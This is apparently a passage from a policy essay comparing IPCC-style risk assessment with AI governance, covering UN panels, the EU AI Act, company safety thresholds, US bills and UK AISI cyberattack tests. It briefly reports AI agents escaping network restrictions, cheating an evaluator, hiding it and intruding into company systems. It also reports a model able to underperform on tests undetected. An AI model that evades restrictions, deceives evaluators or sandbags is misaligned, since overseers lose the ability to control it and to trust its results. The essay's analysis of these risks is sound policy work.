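Governments commissioned the first of these assessments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say their mandate is "to produce an evidence base to inform critical decisions about general-purpose artificial intelligence", meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. They add that the report "does not make specific policy recommendations".

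More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, but the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text. Governments do not approve a summary line by line, so they cannot delete figures as they did from the IPCC's summary in Berlin in 2014. But they also have not agreed to any of the findings, so they can disown them more easily.

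The writers still had to choose what to assess. The 2025 edition included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. For 2026 they narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" from the most advanced systems, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. They explain that uncertainty about these risks is high and that the UN's new panel would cover the broader concerns. That division of work is sensible, but readers most worried about discrimination will find little about it in the newer edition.

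Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is again a choice between false alarms and missed warnings, and Bengio and colleagues leave governments to decide which mistake is worse.

### The UN's scientific panel

Governments created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, when they adopted the UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote. According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, the panel aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for global warming. Its task is to assess published research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report that is policy-relevant but not prescriptive. It can also issue shorter thematic briefs when it considers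 them necessary. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

The panel has 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 applicants, with no more than two from any one country. According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026), the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US representative, quoted by the Philippine outlet Inquirer, said her government would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. In March the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

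The panel resembles the IPCC less than its mandate suggests, because governments do not belong to it or approve what it writes. Tony Oweke, who had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted some way for governments to guide the panel, but richer countries firmly opposed it. Nearly everyone wanted the panel to be independent of technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms. Governments also couldn't agree on detailed working rules, so the resolution leaves much of the procedure open.

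It works much faster than the IPCC, which takes six or seven years to complete an assessment. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, within four months of its first meeting and in time for a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. A brief on the loss of human control followed in September, and a November brief covered how countries can build the skills and institutions to benefit from AI (UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*). The next annual report is due in time for a second conference in New York in May 2027.

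The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) mostly describes evidence, but it also makes some suggestions. The members write that "proactive investment is needed" in languages that AI systems serve badly, and that forums where developers, governments and scientists can talk are "critical". They call a UN-based forum "one promising option", a conclusion that favors the UN, to which the panel belongs. These suggestions are mild, but some delegation at an IPCC approval session would probably have called them prescriptive.

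The September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, is more careful. It covers an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) got round network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, another AI company. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it presents methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options without recommending any. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns in a different tone that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

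Critics nonetheless found a judgment in how the panel framed the incident. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats the break-in mainly as a failure of alignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, when it was also a failure of corporate oversight. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, similarly argues that the July report's supposedly neutral definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it.

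The press release does acknowledge that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", so the dispute is largely about emphasis. But the emphasis affects what a government will do next. Someone who sees a technical problem will want to fund alignment research, while someone who sees negligence will want to penalize the company. Both descriptions can be accurate, as with the income groups in the IPCC's 2014 summary.

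When the July report appeared, Guterres separated the science from decisions about how to use it, much as the IPCC does. "The science is here," he said. "What we do with it is now up to all of us" (UN News, 2026).

### What the EU bans and what it leaves to developers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the clearest official judgment that some AI risks are unacceptable. As adopted, it bans eight practices, including:

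- AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone
- guessing the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons

The Act's preamble calls such practices "unacceptable" because they contradict EU values such as dignity, equality and democracy. This is a value judgment rather than a scientific finding. Elected members of the European Parliament and the governments of the member states made it, courts can interpret it, and the European Commission has to consider every year whether the list needs changing. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

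Under the Act's separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, developers must assess and reduce "systemic risk". This is roughly the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society from what these models can do. The legislators did not say how much of this risk is acceptable.

A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives developers a way to comply, and most large developers have signed at least its safety chapter. Under that chapter, each developer writes its own criteria for accepting systemic risk, explains why they are suitable, and does not proceed with a model whose risks fail them. Every signatory must consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Public authorities have therefore chosen which risks companies must consider, but each company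 decides how much risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge a company's reasoning, and its powers to enforce these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 (BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

### What companies would find intolerable

The code builds on voluntary commitments that sixteen AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish the thresholds at which a model's severe risks, unless adequately reduced, "would be deemed intolerable". They also promised to explain how they had chosen these thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. "Intolerable" expresses a value judgment, like "dangerous" in the climate convention, but each company interprets it for itself.

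Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such safety frameworks in 2025. Most of the frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model could help somebody do, or do by itself. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches the "Critical" level if it could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm.

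Whether a model can help a novice make a weapon is a factual question, though a hard one to test. Companies and legislators make a value judgment when they decide how much harm counts as severe or catastrophic, and evidence about AI could not settle it for them. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law on advanced AI mainly requires companies to disclose how they manage "catastrophic" risks. It sets a much lower threshold for them: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from one incident.

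OpenAI can also release a model that crosses a threshold, provided it first has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Under the framework, an internal group of experts advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a committee of the board can reverse the decision. People outside the company can criticise the decision but have no formal way to contest it.

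### Bills that would let the US government block a model

Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI on 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Of the three bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on AI releases because developers would need approval before each one. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law, so the government already has more influence over releases than statutes give it. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

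The debate has moved quickly since the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it in July. At the time, they wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The revised version, like the other two proposals, would leave stronger state laws in place. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)).

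If Congress passes one of these bills, officials rather than companies will decide what is too dangerous to release. Legislators could write a limit into the law, such as a number of deaths, or they could use a word like "unreasonable" and leave the regulator to interpret it. The regulator would then be in the same position as the climate convention's governments, which have to interpret the word "dangerous" in Article 2.

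### The call for red lines

In September 2025 Maria Ressa announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people had signed, in a speech at the UN General Assembly. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for, and to enforce those limits. The organisers' examples included giving AI systems control of nuclear weapons and letting them copy themselves without human permission.

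The call leaves the choice of red lines to governments, who would have to make it openly and together. They were far from doing so in July 2026, when the UN panel found that countries had contradictory rules and no unified way of managing risk. The panel can't help with nuclear weapons because its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

Bengio signed the call too, so both co-chairs of a panel that must not prescribe policy had already campaigned for a policy. They did so before joining the panel, and its members serve as individuals. But Pachauri's critics used a similar overlap between advocacy and chairing against him in 2005, and governments that dislike the panel's findings could do the same to its co-chairs.

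### Who judges, and who can object?

| Text | Who judges how much risk is too much | Does it present this as a value judgment? | Who can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report and UN panel | Nobody; they leave it to governments | They say that policy is for others, but say less about the values in their own scope and framing | Reviewers before publication of the safety report; critics afterwards |
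| Bans in the EU's AI Act | The European Parliament and member states | Yes, with reasons | Courts, voters and later legislators |
| EU code of practice | Each developer, for its own models | Partly, since developers must justify their criteria | The European Commission |
| Seoul commitments | Each company | Yes, through the word "intolerable" | Nobody formally |
| OpenAI's framework | Its management | Hardly; it gives a definition of severe harm without arguing for it | A committee of its board |
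| US proposals | Congress and a new regulator | Depends on the final wording | Congress and the courts |
| Call for red lines | Governments jointly | Yes | Any government that refuses to agree |

The public has the most say over uses such as social scoring and emotion recognition, which harm people one at a time. For risks that could kill thousands, companies have mainly set the limits now in operation, and only the EU has given outsiders a formal way to challenge those limits.

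### Should developers set the thresholds?

Developers have some good arguments for making this decision themselves. They know their models best and can test them before anyone else has access. They can also revise a threshold within weeks when a new capability appears. The UN panel observes that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up. A legislature that wrote detailed limits in 2023 would probably have got many of them wrong.

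Company thresholds have also changed what developers do, by giving them an agreed point at which to add safeguards or restrict a model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The UN panel found that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded their internal limits.

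The main objection is that developers profit from a release while other people bear much of the risk. A company behind its competitors has a reason to find its own safeguards sufficient. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though it promises to say so publicly. According to the UN panel, nobody outside the companies verifies the thresholds, developers design most of the tests themselves, and government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share.

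In September 2026, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations argued in a letter to Senate leaders that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They cited that summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts, and asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. The White House has since moved slightly in this direction. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

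Auditors can check whether a company has kept to its threshold, but keeping to a threshold doesn't make it the right one. Developers' expertise is a good reason to let them help define and measure dangerous capabilities, just as glaciologists estimate when an ice sheet will become unstable. But knowing how a model works doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether severe harm begins at fifty deaths or at thousands, or how large a chance of it other people should run.

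The argument from speed is harder to dismiss, because until governments set limits, the alternative to a company's threshold is often no threshold at all. But this supports company thresholds only as a stopgap, and companies also try to shape what replaces them. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers. In an opinion piece, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

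### Is there an Article 2 for AI?

Several texts on AI do part of what Article 2 does for the climate, but none gives governments a shared aim and leaves them to interpret it together.

In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, 28 countries and the EU recognised that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to cooperate on understanding and managing such risks but did not commit to preventing any particular outcome. The *Global Digital Compact*, adopted by the UN General Assembly in 2024 with nearly universal support, comes closer to such a commitment. In it, governments undertake to identify and mitigate the risks of emerging technologies and to ensure human oversight. But the compact isn't legally binding, and governments can mitigate a risk, which only means making it smaller, without asking whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

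The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires each party to consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it regards as incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each government decides for itself, so two parties can reach opposite conclusions about the same system and both comply.

The Seoul commitments are the closest in wording to the climate convention, but companies made them, and there is no conference of the parties to decide what "intolerable" means. In 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris, but that summit's declaration contained none. The UN's annual dialogue on AI governance brings all countries together, but the UN says the dialogue is "not a regulatory or enforcement body".

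This leaves a government in a weak position if it thinks a foreign AI company is taking too much risk. A small island state that objects to another country's emissions can point to a goal that country has accepted, as the International Court of Justice did in 2025. There is no comparable agreement on AI for a court to interpret.

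## Which of the IPCC's methods would work for AI, and which would not?

Several of the IPCC's methods would work for AI with little change, including its practice of calling acceptability a value judgment, its separate categories of harm and its published criteria. Its burning-embers diagram is harder to copy because AI has no equivalent of global temperature against which to plot the coloured columns. Nobody appears to have published such a diagram for AI, though a Chinese laboratory has sorted AI risks into coloured zones and researchers at MIT have asked experts to rate them by severity. Line-by-line approval by governments would also be hard to copy, because most findings about AI would be out of date before the process ended.

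### Saying that acceptability is a value judgment

The IPCC could decline to say what is dangerous because the convention's governments could make that judgment. AI doesn't meet this condition, because no treaty gives governments a shared aim to interpret and companies mostly make the judgment about their own models.

Assessors can still separate the evidence in a company's decision from the judgment. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the two levels in the company's framework, for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company also said its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), so the top rating did not mean the company considered the risk unacceptable.

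OpenAI supported its claim about safeguards with tests, including one set in which GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are measurements, but whether 91.5% is enough depends on how much harm could follow from the requests it did not refuse and how much of that harm other people should have to bear. OpenAI's further defences, such as monitoring, reduce the remaining risk but do not settle whether it is acceptable. An assessor following the IPCC's practice would report the refusal rate, estimate what could get past all the defences, and leave others to judge what counts as "sufficiently".

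With AI, though, leaving the judgment to others usually means leaving it to the developer. An AI panel would therefore need to go a little further than the IPCC and state who currently makes the judgment.

### Several reasons for concern

The five reasons for concern were useful because climate change does different kinds of harm and people disagree about which matters most. The same is clearly true of AI. Someone who worries about unfair hiring software and someone who worries about engineered diseases are concerned about different harms, rather than disagreeing about the size of the same one.

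MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the nearest equivalent, a survey of 272 experts. The researchers used the Delphi method, which collects expert judgments over several rounds. The experts rated 24 risks, from loss of privacy to the concentration of power, and considered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democratic norms. Readers can apply their own weights to results in this form, which they could not do with a single AI risk score.

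The choice of categories matters as much as it did for the embers. The survey puts cyberattacks in the same category as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so a reader can't tell from a high rating how much of the experts' concern is about cyberattacks.

An AI panel would also have to decide how to handle benefits. The 2001 embers team removed the blue that stood for gains, and AI assessments have already met a similar objection. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reports that Ireland's representative on the first international AI report considered its tone "excessively negative". It adds that many countries care at least as much about AI's benefits as about its risks. The panel could report benefits alongside risks without subtracting one from the other, since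 the people who gain from AI may not be the people it harms.

### Criteria for key risks

The IPCC's criteria (magnitude, likelihood, timing and ability to respond) make as much sense for AI as for climate. But IPCC authors could draw on thousands of studies when applying them, including projections of crop yields, floods and deaths. For many AI risks, the main evidence about likelihood is expert opinion.

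The MIT survey shows what an assessor can do with such beliefs. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations carried on as they were. The researchers also asked about a future with practical, cost-effective precautions, much as the IPCC distinguishes between high and low adaptation. In that future, the average estimate was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

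Because the 18 risks overlap, nobody should add up their probabilities or treat them as separate forecasts. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, and at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85% likely. Given the overlap, the experts' answers don't imply a figure that high. An average can also hide disagreement, since a 10% average could mean that everyone said 10%, or that one expert in five said 50% and the rest said zero.

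The definition of "catastrophic" has a large effect too. It covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. If $100 billion in damage is as bad as a million deaths, each death counts as $100,000. Economists caused the 1995 dispute by assigning that value to lives in poor countries. Treating two thresholds as equally bad implies an exchange rate between them, though the researchers probably did not intend this one.

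MIT also calls a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established risk management frameworks. Borrowing an existing standard is reasonable, and the IPCC's health team did something similar when it compared heat deaths with road deaths. However, engineers in fields such as aviation can check many of their probabilities against records of past failures. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so people who accept the same standard can still disagree about whether AI exceeds it.

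Experts disagree more deeply about AI catastrophe than about the worst outcomes of climate change. Climate scientists argue about ice sheets and climate sensitivity, but they rely on the same physical laws and evidence from past warm periods. AI experts disagree about whether some of the mechanisms for catastrophe exist at all, and the UN's AI panel gave no probability for a severe loss of control. An AI assessment would do better to publish the spread of expert opinion, with the reasons behind it, than a single average.

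### Risk levels without a thermometer

A burning-embers column needs a scale. Temperature works well because researchers measure it the same way everywhere, it affects all five reasons for concern, and governments can influence it by cutting emissions. The obvious scales for AI work less well. Calendar time is easy to measure, but no government can set a limit on it. The amount of computing used to train a model can be measured and regulated, but models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they do and who can use them.

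Test scores are closer to what matters, but they depend on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, reports that the model solved 63% of the company's easy cybersecurity challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "Elite" ones. It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so even within one set of tests, the labels do not reliably rank difficulty for an AI model. Two evaluators can also give the same model very different scores, unlike two laboratories measuring the same air temperature, which would get nearly the same number.

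*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), by researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, avoids the need for a common scale by setting separate thresholds for each risk. It covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, manipulation and self-replication, and puts models in a green, yellow or red zone for each. In July 2025, all the recent models the researchers tested were in the green or yellow zones.

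Unlike the IPCC's colours, these combine the evidence with a decision about how to respond. Green means that routine deployment is manageable, yellow calls for stronger precautions, and red, which begins at an "intolerable" threshold, requires developers to suspend development or deployment. This is practical for a developer who has to decide whether to release a model. But a red rating in the Shanghai scheme, unlike a red ember, does not let a government accept the evidence and still choose to take the risk.

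### The UK tests behind an illustration

The column below illustrates what would happen if somebody applied the IPCC's 2014 definitions to AI-enabled cyberattack anyway. It is not a published assessment. Its scale is a series of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and records whether AI models can break into them without human help.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Test network | Result |
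|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Small and weakly defended | Succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | A newer version of the same model | The same network | 6 of 10 |
| May | A newer version of the same model | A second network, previously unbeaten | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hardened | Failed every attempt |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Hardened | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs |
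| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardened | Succeeded in all 12 runs |

AISI reported the April results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of that test. No earlier model had finished it, and Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. Shah (2026) reported the May results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

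For the December test, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder network, called Zero Energy, and did not deliberately include a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to beat it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

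GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of that would have been less than 5%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance in capability since April, and the institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

A model gets that rating if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, which a test on one simulated network can't show. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. AISI's test is good evidence for the second condition because AISI gave the models an objective and no further guidance.

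### What the tests leave out

In the IPCC's terms, the tests measure part of the hazard but provide little information about exposure or vulnerability, so they can't establish the risk on their own.

In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) lists the limits that AISI acknowledged in December. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding to them. It was small, had no real users, and lacked the cloud services that most organisations rely on. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also ran the models without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do.

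Most of these limits made the test easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. But AISI noted that the models could do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide. It also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The true danger could therefore be lower or higher than the test suggests.

Evidence about harm comes from other sources. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that software makers were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had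 reported incidents.

The two statements are compatible, because more attackers can use AI without more attacks succeeding. The NCSC found that AI made attackers faster and cut their costs, but that they still exploited familiar weaknesses. Good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

### An illustrative column

Applied to this evidence, the 2014 definitions would give roughly the following column:

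| Transition | Adapted 2014 definition | Illustrative position | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| To moderate risk | Harm is detectable, and AI contributed to it | Between success on the small network and success on the hardened one | Medium |
| To high risk | Harm is severe and widespread | Not reached on the evidence of late 2026 | Low |
| To very high risk | Risk is high on all the criteria for a key risk, with limited ability to respond | Not assessed | None given |

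The case for moderate risk rests on the NCSC's November statement. An author could give that rating about medium confidence at most, because one agency's observations do not show how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. The column is white before September, though real harm could have gone undetected.

The AISI results alone could not turn the column red, because a model that beats a hardened network in a laboratory has not yet harmed anyone. OpenAI's "Critical" label does not correspond to purple, because it describes a capability, while the IPCC's label describes harm to people or ecosystems and their ability to cope.

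For very high risk, the missing evidence is about defence. The NCSC said that the attack tools it had seen were easy to detect, although later ones might not be. In September Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A test with active defenders on the network would show which of these points matters more, and AISI said in April that it planned such tests.

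Some of the missing pieces are value judgments, which further tests can't supply. Somebody has to decide what counts as severe. A single attack that killed nobody but did $20 billion of damage would exceed California's legal threshold for catastrophe but fall short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. Even if everyone agreed that the risk was high, a government might accept it because the same models help defenders find and repair flaws.

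The scale itself is the biggest weakness, because attackers do not all have the models that AISI tests, whereas everyone lives under the same atmosphere. The NCSC attributed the autumn's attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the best models by six to ten months in cyber ability, and a later comparison showed a smaller gap. Harm could therefore become severe as existing capabilities spread, even if the best models do not improve.

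An assessor could respond by drawing several columns, as the IPCC did in 2019 for different paths of development. One column might assume that safeguards hold and defenders are well prepared, and another that attackers have unrestricted models and companies are slow to fix flaws. This would be more honest than drawing a single column, and governments could see that they can lower the risk by improving defences as well as by restricting models.

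### Confidence ratings and company evidence

The IPCC's confidence scale would be easy to apply to AI, because authors can rate the strength and agreement of any evidence. It worked for climate partly because many research groups study the same questions and publish their methods, which is only partly true of AI. For example, AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results for one company's models, though it expects to test others. An AI panel would often have to report low confidence, and explain repeatedly that this doesn't mean low probability.

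Pouget and colleagues point out that the most current data on what AI models can do and how people use them is proprietary, and that researchers often publish important work without peer review. They suggest trusted intermediaries that could collect company data, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest. Government institutes already do part of this. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* combines classified intelligence and industry knowledge with published research. Such evidence is more current than journal articles, but outsiders cannot check all of it. The journal reviewers made the same complaint about the updated embers diagram.

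AI also differs from climate in that a model can deliberately change how it behaves when researchers measure it, which an ice sheet cannot do. OpenAI reports that when its researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. The situation was artificial, and OpenAI found the model better aligned overall than its predecessor. Still, because a model may underperform on purpose, failing a test for a dangerous capability is weaker evidence of safety than passing it is of danger. Confidence ratings for AI should reflect that difference.

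People's responses to a warning can also change the risk. If an assessor warns of a weakness in an AI system, companies may fix it and attackers may look for it. Climate risks also depend on behaviour, but a warning about sea level rise does not speed it up.

### Should governments approve the findings?

Proposals for an "IPCC for AI" go back at least to October 2023. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) proposed a body to circulate validated research and build consensus about the most important risks. They acknowledged that it would need broad international support and some way to avoid politicisation. Two of the seven authors, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, ran AI companies at the time.

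Those two needs conflict. Approval gives governments a stake in the findings, and Pouget and colleagues value the negotiation because it builds relationships among officials who later meet elsewhere. But approval also lets governments delay or remove what they dislike. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the appeal of a body that combines independently developed models into one assessment, but likewise warns that developers and governments would press it to present risks conservatively.

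The workshop report supports this warning by saying that the IPCC has understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections, but the IPCC's worst omission, on ice loss in 2007, came mainly from disagreement among scientists. The figures that governments deleted in Berlin are better evidence of political pressure. The government of a country with a leading AI company would have at least as strong a motive to delete an unwelcome comparison.

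The more decisive objection is that the IPCC's process is too slow for AI. The IPCC could spend years on a report because its main findings changed slowly. It allows at least eight weeks for review of a second draft alone. Mythos Preview failed to beat AISI's second test network in April 2026, and a newer version beat the network about five weeks later. A draft chapter that correctly described the network as unbeaten when it went out for review could have been wrong before the reviewers sent in their comments.

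Pouget and colleagues proposed that the UN produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved as in the IPCC, while independent scientists outside the UN assess the most advanced AI at least once a year. They thought a purely scientific UN panel might dilute the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

Governments have since chosen something close to the arrangement that Pouget and colleagues advised against, with two fairly quick, independent assessments and no slower one that commits governments to anything.

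Governments could agree that some AI risk is intolerable before experts agree how likely it is. European governments adopted the 2 °C limit on little evidence, and island states won the 1.5 °C goal before researchers had studied it closely. These cases cast some doubt on the claim by Pouget and colleagues that shared science is a precondition for progress on problems such as climate change.

National reporting could help supply the evidence. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes how governments could collect data within a common UN framework, as they already do for epidemics and nuclear safety. This would cost the UN less than gathering the data itself. It would work less well where a government has no technical institute or wants to protect a national company.

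The cyberattack column suggests another way to use government approval. The definition of severe harm can stay the same while test results change within months. Governments could therefore negotiate the definitions slowly, even line by line, and let independent experts update the evidence and the position of each transition as often as necessary. Delegates would then approve the part that consists mostly of value judgments, where they have the best claim to a say, and could not delete a test result they disliked. The arrangement would still need the consent of the United States, which is home to OpenAI and Anthropic and voted against appointing the UN panel.
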